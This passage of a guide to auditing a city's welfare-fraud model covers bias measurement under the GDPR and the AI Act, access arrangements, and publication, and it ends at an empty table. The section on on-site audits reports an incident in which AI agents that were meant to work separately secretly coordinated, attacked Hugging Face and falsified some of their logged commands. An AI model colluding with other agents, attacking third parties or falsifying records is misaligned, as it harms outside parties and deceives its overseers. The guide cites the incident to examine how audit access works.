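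In tests on two US census datasets, P2NIA estimated fairness gaps accurately from fairly small samples. It succeeded where other synthetic data failed because its generators were designed to preserve the counts linking group, true outcome and model output. However, the competing method was weak because it chose each characteristic at random from all possible values, and so tested the model on a population unlike any real one.

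Most of the tests also used an ε of 10, which gives much less protection than the values of 0.01 to about 1.1 that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues list as typical. Accuracy fell as protection increased, and in the larger dataset the synthetic methods gave unstable results at intermediate levels. Changing values at random gave more predictable results, but their accuracy improved more slowly as protection decreased. The auditor knows the probability of each random change and can therefore correct for the changes on average.

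For a simple parity audit, P2NIA's synthetic rows offer little advantage over noisy totals. They give an accurate gap between groups only because the generator preserved the counts, and the auditor could have calculated the gap directly from those. A later comparison of districts would be reliable only if the generator had also preserved the differences between districts. Synthetic rows are more useful for testing the auditor's software before the real data arrive, because errors in them won't affect the audit's results.

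P2NIA also depends on the audited company being honest. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the method doesn't prove that the outputs came from the model, so the company could change them before sending the data.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

The Oxford simulations tested models that give yes-or-no answers, compared two groups at a time, and used US data in which everyone's group and true outcome were known. The welfare model also makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to flag someone, and measuring a parity gap doesn't require true outcomes. The results apply less well to a comparison of error rates, because a city knows who committed fraud only among the people it has investigated. European authorities also often have no record of people's ethnicity.

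The general patterns should hold for the city too, because they follow from how samples and statistical relationships work. Zaccour and colleagues found similar results with four types of model and several fairness measures. Their exact limits are less transferable. The smaller group made up about 43% of their parole data and 21% of their insurance data, but makes up 15% of the city's claimants, so a sample of 1,000 would be less reliable for the city. Zaccour and colleagues also tested one problem at a time, and they warn that several together would probably make a dataset unusable.

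### Checking the data received

An auditor should ask the city for a written list of everything it removed, altered or generated, then check the data against information from another source. A synthetic table could correctly show that 10% of claimants are flagged and 15% were born outside the EU, yet still hide the gap, so the auditor needs the four real totals or a spot check of original files. The table applies these checks to a parity audit.

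| Reduction | Effect on the result | How to notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Names and unneeded fields removed, original flags kept | Usually safe | Compare randomly chosen rows with the original files |
| Noise added to totals for large groups | Usually safe with an ε of 0.5 or more | Ask for ε and compare the typical noise with the smallest total |
| Fewer records | Safe if both groups are large enough | Count the smaller group and calculate the confidence interval |
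| Weak fields removed before the model runs again | Safe if the flags stay the same | Get the full list of inputs and compare new flags with the original ones |
| Model outputs withheld | Safe only with many more records and an accurate copy of the model | Test the copy on decisions already known |
| Synthetic records that preserve the link between group and flag | Safe only for questions the preserved counts can answer | Ask which counts the generator preserved and compare them with real totals |
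| Important fields removed before the model runs again | Misleading | Look for flags that change when the complete file is used |
| More values missing in one group | Misleading | Count the blanks in each field separately for each group |
| Noise added to totals for very small groups | Misleading | Look for negative counts or subtotals that don't add up |
| Other synthetic records | Misleading | Look for impossible combinations and rows with no matching original file |
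| Records from a different population | Misleading | Compare ages, rents and household sizes with the city's own statistics |

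## Measuring bias when ethnicity, health or religion is protected data

Even with complete, unaltered records, an auditor can't measure a gap between groups if the records don't show who belongs to which group. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) describes a public agency that uses a model to find students who claim too large a grant by registering a false address. The model considers only the type of education, the student's age and the distance from the parents' home. None of these reveals ethnicity, but any of them may be a proxy for it, which means it is correlated closely enough with ethnicity that the model treats ethnic groups differently. The agency can't check this without knowing the students' ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR forbids it to use unless an exception applies.

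Four of the six characteristics that EU discrimination law protects are also special-category data and so fall under the ban: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover age or sex, so an auditor who compares men with women needs only an Article 6 ground.

### Whether country of birth is special-category data

The welfare audit compares claimants by birthplace, which Article 9 doesn't mention. The CJEU considered how birthplace relates to ethnicity in *Jyske Finans* (2017), a discrimination case. A Danish car-finance company had asked a customer for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia. The court held, in a passage van Bekkum quotes, that ethnic origin "cannot be determined on the basis of a single criterion".

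The court has since taken a broad view of Article 9 itself. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner disclosed special-category data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, birthplace may be special-category data if someone could infer ethnicity from it.

A yes-or-no field for "born outside the EU" reveals little about a person's ethnicity, because it groups together people from Switzerland, Morocco and Vietnam, so it probably falls outside Article 9. The exact country of birth, combined with a name or first language, is much more likely to fall within it. An auditor who plans to use birthplace as a proxy for ethnicity should have an Article 9 exception ready, whichever form the data takes.

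*Jyske Finans* also limits what the audit can prove. If birthplace alone doesn't establish ethnic origin, a 3-point gap by birthplace doesn't by itself establish ethnic discrimination. To show ethnic discrimination, the auditor needs data on ethnicity, and Article 9 clearly applies to that data.

### Exceptions an auditor might use

Article 9 lists ten exceptions, most of which have nothing to do with audits. Three are worth considering in detail.

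**Explicit consent** means that a person expressly agrees to a specified use of their data, has a real choice, and can withdraw. Van Bekkum thinks organisations often cannot obtain valid consent because the people they ask depend on them, as benefit claimants depend on the city. Consent is easier to defend if a university or statistics office asks the question, the city never learns who answered, and refusing has no effect on benefits.

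The **substantial public interest** exception applies only if EU or national law provides for the use, so an auditor can't rely on the importance of fighting discrimination alone. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of data protection and contain specific safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed organisations to use sensitive data to remove bias from AI. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 could be a model for one. It lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equal treatment, but not to make decisions about particular people.

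**Research and statistics** also need a basis in EU or national law. Dutch law, for example, allows research with special-category data if it serves a public interest, if asking for explicit consent is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and if safeguards protect the people concerned. This may help a university audit the welfare model, but it would hardly help a company that checks its own product in private. An outside auditor can therefore have a stronger legal basis for using ethnicity data than the organisation it audits.

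Another exception covers legal claims. A lawyer could rely on it to represent a claimant who alleges discrimination, but not to search generally for possible victims.

### Criminal records

Article 10 of the GDPR regulates data on criminal convictions and offences separately from special-category data. Only an official authority may control the use of these data, unless EU or national law authorises someone else and provides safeguards, so consent alone is not enough. The rule would apply to an audit of a reoffending model such as COMPAS if the audit took place in the EU.

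The welfare audit can probably avoid Article 10 if it compares only flag rates, because a flag marks a file for review and doesn't record an offence. But comparing error rates requires the outcomes of fraud investigations, which may fall under Article 10 even if the city punishes fraud with an administrative fine. The CJEU held in 2021, in a case about penalty points for drivers, that an offence can be criminal under Article 10 even if national law calls it administrative. This is a reason to start with flag rates and ask for investigation outcomes only if the first result justifies it.

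### The debate over a new exception

Lawyers were arguing about these limits before the AI Act existed. In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) asked whether the GDPR needed a new exception. In favour of one, they noted that it would let organisations test their systems for discrimination, and that such testing fits the idea of building non-discrimination into a system from the start.

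One argument against collecting protected data to measure bias is that a register of everyone's ethnicity or religion is dangerous even if its makers mean well. The German occupiers of the Netherlands found Jews by using population registers that recorded religion. Thieves can also steal such data. Companies could use bias testing as an excuse to collect data they want for other reasons, and measuring a gap between groups doesn't oblige anyone to close it.

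The best evidence of what happens without such data comes from the United States. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats the federal government as a 50-year experiment in data minimisation. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets agencies collect only what they need for their statutory tasks and restricts how they share it. Another law makes agencies seek approval and public comment before they add a question to a form. In 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial groups equally. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

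The researchers read all 25 available plans agencies wrote in response, and 21 listed missing demographic data as an obstacle. They also studied ten agencies that handle many claims, and none systematically collected demographic data that it could link to how its programmes performed. Tax officials said privacy laws stopped them from obtaining demographic data from the Census Bureau. The housing department recorded race only for people who received disaster grants, so nobody could tell whether it had rejected some groups more often. Food stamp officials sometimes guessed applicants' race by looking at them, and continued to do so into the early 2020s.

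In almost all of the 531 public responses to the government's request for comments, respondents wanted more data or more detailed figures. But 13 of the 25 plans contained at most a partial or generic proposal for getting them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that data minimisation "should not function as a license for blindness to disparities".

Minimisation was only part of the problem. Agencies also had old computer systems and too few staff, and some organisations resisted collecting data for fear of what it would reveal. The comparison with Europe is imperfect. The Privacy Act ties data to an agency's existing tasks and has no clear exception for measuring bias, whereas under the GDPR an audit can be a purpose of its own. Article 9 is therefore the greater obstacle in Europe. But the American experience weakens the idea that limiting the collection of sensitive data always protects minorities,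 because officials who guessed people's race still recorded it, but less accurately.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

EU lawmakers first created a narrow exception in Article 10(5) of the AI Act, only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced it with Article 4a and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

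Article 4a covers providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and bring it into use under their own name. Deployers use an AI system. Providers of high-risk systems may use special-category data to detect and correct bias as part of their duty to check training, validation and test data. They can already do this to prepare for that duty, which starts later. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other systems and models, may use such data to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A city that bought its fraud model is a deployer, while a city that had the model built and runs it under its own name is both a provider and a deployer.

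Article 4a solves some of the problems that van Bekkum found in Article 10(5). The old rule didn't cover deployers, who know most about how a system works in practice. It also covered only bias in development data, which ruled out monitoring a finished system. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had said that the Dutch dating app Breeze must correct its algorithm's discriminatory effects, but the company could not use the exception because dating apps are not high-risk. It could use the one in Article 4a. Deployers can now also examine actual decisions, because their part of the article isn't limited to development data.

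The use of data must be "strictly necessary". For van Bekkum, this means choosing the least intrusive method that works, and often a sample instead of everyone's data. A sample-size calculation is therefore part of the legal argument. The controller must also meet six conditions:

- **(a) No adequate alternative.** Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, cannot do the job effectively. The city could cite the evidence that synthetic records often hide gaps. It could not meet this condition if a statistics office was able to supply anonymous totals that answered the question.
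- **(b) Technical protection.** The controller must limit reuse by technical means and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- **(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data, and the controller must document their access.
- **(d) No other parties.** Nobody else may receive or access the data.
- **(e) Deletion.** The controller must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Correcting the model quickly could therefore destroy the evidence of what was wrong with it, so the auditor should get signed totals before the city changes anything.
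- **(f) Written reasons.** The controller's records must explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The controller also needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. Van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible ground for providers of high-risk systems. The city can't use that ground as a deployer, because the second paragraph of Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias, so it would have to rely on its public task. Article 4a also doesn't cover criminal records, since these are not special-category data.

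The final text is stricter than the one the Commission proposed. Under that draft, high-risk providers' use of the data had only to be "necessary", and everyone else's had to be "necessary and proportionate". In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported widening the exception in principle, because undetected bias may harm far more people than the testing does. But they asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity, to limit the exception for systems that are not high-risk to sufficiently serious cases, and to give examples.

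Lawmakers restored the strict necessity requirement and specified which biases count. They added the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. They did not set a separate threshold of seriousness in the article, so a company could still argue that even a small risk of unlawful discrimination is enough. The EDPB and EDPS also stress that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising the use of sensitive data under Article 4a. An auditor in doubt should therefore ask a data protection authority rather than the market surveillance authority.

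### What the ban on sharing leaves for an outside auditor

Article 4a lets providers and deployers use special-category data to find discrimination, but an independent auditor is neither, so the article gives the auditor no right to use such data. Condition (d) also stops the city from passing on data that it uses under the article. The condition covers data "otherwise accessed by other parties", so even letting the auditor read the data on a screen in the city's office would breach it.

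Van Bekkum sees limiting the number of parties that hold the data as one of the main ways lawmakers kept the exception narrow, but it also means that the city tests itself.

It is unclear whether a hired firm that acts as the city's processor is an "other party". The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes processors, but Article 4a doesn't use that term. Excluding processors from "other parties" as well makes practical sense, because many public bodies store all their data with outside hosting companies, and condition (c) allows for access by authorised people. Including them fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and also the principle, repeated by the EDPB and EDPS, that exceptions to Article 9 should be narrow. A city that wants to use a processor should ask its data protection authority first. Even if the more lenient reading is correct, a processor would not be very independent.

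An outside auditor still has several options:

- **Obtain totals only.** The auditor writes the program, the city runs it on its own computers, and the auditor receives anonymous counts for each group. Article 4a doesn't restrict anonymous counts. The weakness is that the auditor has to trust the data the city put in, although encrypted computation can reduce this problem.
- **Use a different exception.** Condition (d) applies to data used under Article 4a. The city may hold some sensitive data for other reasons, such as health information in disability claims. If national research law allows a university to use that information, Article 4a should not stand in the way.
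- **Move the flags instead.** If a statistics office already holds the sensitive attribute, the city can send it coded flags. A fraud flag is personal data but not special-category data, so nothing that condition (d) protects leaves the place where it is stored.
- **Involve a regulator.** A data protection authority can demand access to personal data under its own powers. It could hardly supervise Article 4a if condition (d) kept it out.

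Moving the flags is the best of these options for a dispute about ethnicity, because a body with no stake in the result does the matching. Van Bekkum thinks condition (d) could allow a similar arrangement, in which a national statistics office gives a provider anonymised data that the office collected lawfully.

### Ways to obtain the missing attribute

Suppose the auditor wants to compare ethnic groups, but the city has no record of ethnicity. In the examples below, a minority makes up 15% of claimants, and the model flags 13% of the minority and 10% of everyone else.

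#### Asking people

People's own answers are generally the most accurate source, and the US health department calls them the "gold standard". According to Gupta and colleagues, voluntary questions on a form reach the right people, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Compulsory questions may put people off applying, and in the EU a compulsory answer would not count as consent. A separate survey of a random sample burdens fewer people and lets the researchers choose better categories, but it costs more and must include extra people from small groups.

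Non-response can hide a gap completely. Suppose 60% of claimants whom the model didn't flag answer the question. Of those it did flag, 40% of the majority answer but only 30% of the minority, who trust the city less. Among those who answer, the flag rate is then about 7% in both groups, so the 3-point gap disappears. A larger survey would give a more precise estimate but wouldn't remove the error. The auditor can check whether flagged people answered less often overall, but not whether this differed by ethnicity, because nobody knows the ethnicity of those who didn't answer. Asking before the model scores anyone is safer.

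#### Linking to official statistics

The US Social Security Administration no longer asks people their race directly and instead links its records to Census Bureau surveys. In the welfare case, the city would send the national statistics office a coded list of claimants showing who was flagged. The office would match the list to its own records, count the flagged and unflagged people in each group, and give the auditor only the totals.

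No claimant has to answer a new question, and neither the city nor the auditor learns anyone's ethnicity. Random matching errors do little harm. If the office linked 5% of claimants to the wrong person, the measured gap would shrink from 3 points to about 2.85. Missing matches are a bigger problem if they mostly affect one group, such as people who have recently arrived. The office must also hold suitable data and have legal permission to use them this way. Many European countries record birthplace or nationality but not ethnicity.

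General statistics cannot replace this matching. Van Bekkum based the student-grant example on an audit in which published figures on ethnicity by postcode were probably unsuitable, because they described all residents and students with grants may be a very different group. Welfare claimants may also differ greatly from residents as a whole.

#### Using a trusted third party

If no official body holds the attribute, a university or non-profit could collect it from volunteers without sharing it with the city or the auditor. The city would send this third party coded flags, as it would to a statistics office. The third party would publish totals, suppress very small groups and delete the link between people and codes afterwards.

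This third party needs its own legal basis, normally explicit consent, and its survey will have non-response like any other. It also becomes an attractive target for thieves. There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet, in *Fairness versus Privacy*, write that methods for analysing bias while preserving privacy exist but have been studied too little. An auditor who chooses this route should first test it on a few hundred people and compare their flag rate with the rate for all claimants.

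#### Inferring it from names and addresses

Auditors can also estimate ethnicity statistically, for example from a claimant's surname and district. Suppose 40% of people with the claimant's surname belong to the minority, which gives odds of 40 to 60. If minority members are three times as likely as others to live in the claimant's district, the odds become 120 to 60, or a 67% probability. The calculation assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group. The auditor can count everyone above a cut-off, such as 50%, as a full member of the minority, or count this claimant as 0.67 of a member.

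This method is cheap and covers nearly everyone. The US Treasury prefers it because it avoids large-scale data sharing and the legal reviews that sharing requires. But its errors can be serious. Suppose the method correctly identifies 80% of the minority but wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as minority. Because the majority is much larger, about a quarter of the people labelled as minority are not. If these errors are unrelated to the flags, the measured gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.1, and the auditor needs about twice as many records to detect it.

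Errors in inferring people's ethnicity are often related to whether the system flags them. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) used location to infer race in public data on US mortgage applications. Assigning applicants to a race when the probability passed a cut-off generally made the gap in approval rates look too large, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off. One likely reason is that a cut-off picks out people in the most segregated areas, whose applications may fare worse than those of minority members elsewhere. Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each race tended to make the gap look too small.

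In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) calculate the full range of gaps between groups that are possible when the data don't record who belongs to which group. Suppose 40 of the 100 claimants in a district belong to a minority, and a model flags 10 claimants. If all 10 are from the minority, the model flags 25% of the minority and none of the majority. If all 10 are from the majority, it flags about 17% of the majority and none of the minority. The district totals fit both cases. The range narrows only if names and addresses identify people's groups almost perfectly, so an auditor should publish the range and not just one estimate.

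Inferring ethnicity doesn't avoid Article 9 either. An auditor who labels a named claimant "probably Moroccan" has created special-category data, even if the label is wrong. Inference also exposes people who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. It is most useful for deciding whether a better study is worth its cost.

#### Inventing test persons

Invented claimants avoid all of these problems. They work well for testing a model that processes application letters, where a name or a mention of a mosque may influence the result. They are much less useful if the model uses only rent, household size and work history, because the auditor would need to know how these differ between ethnic groups. A statistics office could supply that information as totals, but it could also count how many people the model flags in each group.

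## Choosing the form of access and writing the access agreement

Once an auditor knows which data the audit needs, the auditor and the auditee have to agree on how the auditor will access the data. The auditee can publish totals, answer queries, run the auditor's program, let the auditor work on a secure computer or in its offices, or hand over a full copy. Forms of access that reveal more to the auditor usually also expose more personal data.

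Negotiators should keep access to the model separate from access to people's records. A city could give the auditor its model file without any claimants' records, and the auditor could then test the model on invented claimants.

| Form of access | What the auditor can find | What it exposes | Main cost | Who could distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Gaps between the groups the auditee counted | Almost nothing, unless a group is tiny | A few days of the auditee's time | The auditee, by miscounting or choosing a favourable period |
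| Query interface | How the model responds to chosen inputs | Any real files submitted, and clues to the model's design | Building the interface | The auditee, by returning false answers |
| Auditor's code, run by the auditee | Whatever the program counts | The results and the auditor's method | Several rounds of corrections | The auditee, by changing the data or the output |
| Secure room or remote desktop | Patterns and errors in individual records | Records, to a few named people | Preparing the computer and checking what leaves it | Whoever prepares the records or approves the results |
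| Work on the auditee's premises | How staff created the records and what is missing | Records, original files and internal discussions | Staff time on both sides | The auditee, through what it shows and whom the auditor may meet |
| Full copy | Almost anything, including answers to later questions | Everything in the copy, for as long as it exists | Security at the auditor's end | The auditee, by supplying the wrong version, or the auditor, by mistake |

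### Access without seeing the records

Totals cost little to produce and reveal little, but the auditor has to trust whoever counted them. A query interface gives the auditor more control, although outsiders can use one to extract some of the training data, as Goyal and colleagues point out. This risk is a fair reason for the auditee to limit queries, but it doesn't justify returning only yes-or-no answers, which make false replies undetectable.

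If the city runs the auditor's program and returns only counts, the auditor can't see problems in the data, such as half the birthplace fields being blank, unless the program counts them. The program should therefore start by counting blanks, duplicates and impossible dates. Each time the auditor corrects the program, the city has to run it again. The city can also read the program before running it and learn exactly what the auditor is looking for.

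### Reading records where the auditee keeps them

In the Dutch childcare benefit affair, the tax administration punished parents severely for small mistakes. Zaccour and colleagues write that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the affair using only counts that compared men and women. But the institute's own 2022 report, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, describes much fuller access and a comparison by origin.

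The institute demanded individual records for everyone who received the benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people). It specified 15 fields per person, including nationality, date of birth and whether each type of check had selected the person. It did not request names, addresses or incomes. The tax administration's data staff compiled the records, and the institute's team analysed them on site, using the administration's laptops and software. This arrangement combined a secure environment with work on the auditee's premises.

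In 2014, the tax administration's risk model selected 2.69% of recipients of foreign origin for a manual check, compared with 0.33% of recipients of Dutch origin. Individual records also let the institute test other explanations. For all types of check combined, people of foreign origin were still selected more often when the institute compared people of the same sex, with similar numbers of children or with the same type of childcare. The institute did not investigate the cause of the difference. The case law of the EU's Court of Justice did not require it to, because a considerable difference between groups is enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. The tax administration then had to disprove that presumption in each complainant's case.

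Getting access took time. The institute began talks with the tax administration in March 2021 and published its report in September 2022. Part of the delay arose because another department held the data on suspected fraud. The institute requested that data in autumn 2021 and received it at the end of February 2022.

### Working on the auditee's premises

On the auditee's premises, an auditor can question staff and ask for missing data, but the auditee controls who comes in, for how long and to examine what. An investigation at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates both points. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, and describe the visit in *Brief independent investigation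 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions, such as which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. One of the questions came from OpenAI. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The researchers could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data, and they spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis.

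The investigation was originally planned to last two days. The researchers started with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, and for the last visit it supplied 1,196 records of agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the records were missing small parts, so the researchers believed they had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. Both return visits led them to revise their report substantially, so the investigation would have been much weaker if the agreement had limited it to the first two days.

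Even complete records can be wrong. About 7% of the records contained commands the agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed any.

The access was narrow, but it produced findings that outsiders could not have obtained through a query interface. The weakest part of the agreement was OpenAI's right to redact "non-public" information, because that term covers nearly everything an investigator learns on site. An auditee can't justify such a broad right by citing the GDPR, which protects only personal data.

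### Taking a full copy

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) spent two years trying to obtain the code, model file and training data of a system that governments use to assess people seeking public services. Its journalists made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), only Rotterdam provided the model file, after a year of negotiations. The city sent the training data by accident, inside the source code of some charts.

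With all this material, the journalists could prove ethnic and gender discrimination in Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model and show how it arose, as they explain in an article for the Pulitzer Center. Flag rates alone would have revealed a gap but not its cause. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

The accident also shows that a chart file can contain the individual records behind the chart, so whoever approves results leaving a secure room should inspect the file as well as the image. In the welfare case, a full copy of the data would put 60,000 people's rent, family details and medical notes on the auditor's computer, although the auditor needs only two fields to answer the question.

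### Choosing access for the welfare audit

The best choice for the welfare audit is the two-field table of flags and birthplaces, with a random code in each row, followed by checks in the city's offices. The auditor calculates the gap on its own computer, where the city can't follow the analysis. The auditor then visits the city to check the table in both directions:

- **From the table to the files.** The auditor picks 200 rows and compares them with the original files. As calculated earlier, 100 should describe unflagged people born outside the EU and 100 should describe flagged people listed as born in the EU.
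- **From the files to the table.** The auditor picks 100 cases from the fraud investigators' own register and looks for them in the table. This can reveal flagged people whom the city left out altogether, which the first check cannot do. To hide a 3-point gap this way, the city would have to leave out about 300 of its 6,000 flagged claimants. A random selection of 100 cases would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them.

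At ten minutes each, the 300 checks would take 50 hours, or just over six working days. At the €500 a day assumed earlier, that is about €3,100. A city employee can open each file at the page that shows the birthplace or the model's decision, so the auditor doesn't see the medical notes. The auditor has to give the city the row codes so that the employee can find the files. Because these codes link the rows to people, the auditor should treat the table as personal data even though it contains so little.

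The city's lawyers might prefer to publish four totals, which would expose nobody, but then the city would be auditing itself. They might also suggest that the auditor use the table in a secure room. That would protect little because the table is so simple, and it would let the city watch the auditor work. Running files through the model again would be more intrusive because it would require 3,540 complete files and create new fraud scores. The auditor would need to do that only if the city had not kept last year's flags.

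If the table shows a gap and the auditor needs rent, household size and work history to explain it, a secure room is the right choice for this second stage.

### What the agreement should contain

**Purpose.** The agreement should state the audit question and what happens if the auditor finds a gap. Otherwise, the city could refuse to share the data fields needed to explain the gap. The auditor should also be free to publish both groups' flag rates, not just whether the gap reaches 3 points. In the Dutch case, the risk model's gap in 2014 was only 2.4 points, but the model selected people of foreign origin about eight times as often as the other group.

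An annex to the access agreement should define each data field, name the department that holds it and explain how staff recorded it. For example, officials at the Dutch tax administration had typed the label "intent or gross negligence" into free-text notes in no standard form, so a search could miss some people and wrongly include others. The EDPB has published a non-binding audit method with templates that specify the data auditors need, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 18 Jun* (2024).

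The agreement should limit the number of real files an auditor may use and set a separate, much higher limit for invented claimants. It should also let the auditor replace unusable files, specify the model version, and require the city to keep that version available until the audit ends.

**Logging.** If data leaks, the city needs to know who opened which file. The auditor needs a record of what it received and when. But a log of every calculation would show the city which findings the auditor was pursuing. If the auditor works on the city's computers, only a security officer should be able to open the detailed log, and only after a suspected breach.

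The agreement should name the people who may see records. Two analysts are enough for the welfare audit. Their duty of confidentiality should cover claimants' data and specified trade secrets, but not the findings. The agreement should also let the auditor choose its software and forbid uploading files to an outside AI service without a processing contract.

### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the use of data and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures against them. Cen and Alur note that the controller must do another assessment if the risk changes, and that fines for breaking these rules can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide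 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The welfare audit probably needs a data protection impact assessment. Guidelines issued by EU data protection authorities in 2017 list nine signs of high risk, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. The spot checks meet two of them because they involve highly personal files about people who depend on the city. The main risks are that someone learns that a claimant was flagged, that a copy of a file leaks or that a caseworker uses the audit against a claimant. The auditor can reduce these risks by using codes instead of names, reading files only in the city's offices and keeping the results of individual checks from caseworkers.

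The assessment can be short, because most of its content is already in the sample-size calculation and the agreement. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which has up to eight weeks to reply and can extend that by six. The auditor should also ask for the city's impact assessment of the fraud model itself. It may show which inputs the city considered risky and whether anyone tested for bias.

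### Informing claimants

Article 14 of the GDPR requires an auditor that obtains claimants' personal data from the city to inform the claimants. The notice must explain who the auditor is, why and on what legal ground it uses the data, where the data came from, how long it will keep the data and what rights the claimants have. The auditor normally has to provide this notice within a month of receiving the data.

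Article 14(5)(b) exempts the controller from informing people if this is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The exemption is mainly meant for archiving, research and statistics, and EU regulators expect controllers with other purposes not to rely on it routinely. The controller must still protect people's rights and interests, for example by publishing the notice.

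For the table, the auditor has a good case for using the exception. At €1 a letter, writing to 60,000 claimants would cost €60,000, four times as much as the €15,000 audit in the earlier example. The auditor would also need everyone's name and address, which it should not have. However, if the city is already due to send a letter to all claimants, it should add a paragraph about the audit, which would cost almost nothing. The notice should go out before the export, so that claimants know about the audit in time to object.

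The exception is much harder to justify for the 300 people whose files the auditor checks. The city can write to them on the auditor's behalf soon after the visit, so the auditor never needs their addresses. Writing beforehand would reveal which files the auditor was going to check. The letter should not mention whether the model flagged the person, since someone else in the household might open it.

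### Deleting data without losing the evidence

An auditor who deletes the table can no longer use it to answer criticism, but keeping it indefinitely would breach the storage limitation principle. An auditor who only worked on the auditee's computers has no copy to delete, but then depends on the auditee to preserve the evidence. The two sides can solve both problems by preserving a fixed copy under someone else's control:

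1. On the day of the export, the city saves an unchangeable copy of the table. Both sides calculate its digital fingerprint and sign a record of it.
2. The auditor keeps its program, the random numbers used for the selection, the totals, and a count of how many checked rows matched the files.
3. The auditor publishes its findings and deletes its copy of the table three months later, including any backups, unless a specific dispute is still open.
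4. The city, or preferably an independent body such as a public archive, keeps the saved copy for a further nine months and then deletes it too.

During that year, another expert can confirm that the fingerprint matches, run the program and check whether it gives the same totals. A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the table since the export, so the auditor still needs the spot checks to test whether the table was correct to begin with. The auditor should fingerprint the whole table rather than single rows, because a row has so few possible values that someone could easily guess its content from its fingerprint.

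Whoever holds the saved copy also needs a legal basis for keeping it and a reason for the chosen retention period. The city's ordinary files can't replace the copy, because staff keep updating them and a later export would give different totals. If a claimant goes to court over the finding, the parties can extend the retention period for the data relevant to the case.

### Publishing the results

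The agreement should set a minimum size for published groups, such as ten people, and require the auditor to check whether readers could work out a hidden number. Suppose the model flagged 412, 390, 325 and 3 people born outside the EU in four districts, and the report gives the total as 1,130. If the report hid only the 3, anyone could recover it by subtracting the other numbers from the total. The auditor could instead combine that district with a neighbouring one and publish 328 for the two together. The auditor should also take care with groups of any size in which the model flagged everyone or no one, because the figure reveals each member's result.

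The minimum group size should be no higher than privacy requires. If the city insisted on at least 500 people per group, it could keep disparities in many smaller groups out of the report. The auditor should apply the rule, and the city should be able to point out mistakes but not add exceptions after seeing the results.

The auditee can reasonably ask to review the report for factual errors, personal data and genuine trade secrets. The Dutch institute's arrangement is a good model. The tax administration checked the description of the benefit system and reviewed the analysis code, but it did not see the institute's interpretation beforehand. Both sides learned the findings on the day of publication. OpenAI had much more influence. Besides requesting redactions, it gave feedback on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response.

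For the welfare audit, ten working days would be enough for the city to review the facts. The auditor should decide which corrections to accept and publish the city's reply alongside the report. If the city demands a redaction for secrecy, the report should show where something is missing. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions.

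### Warning signs

Restrictive clauses often look like ordinary precautions. These are examples of wording that a city might propose:

| Proposed wording | Possible effect | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
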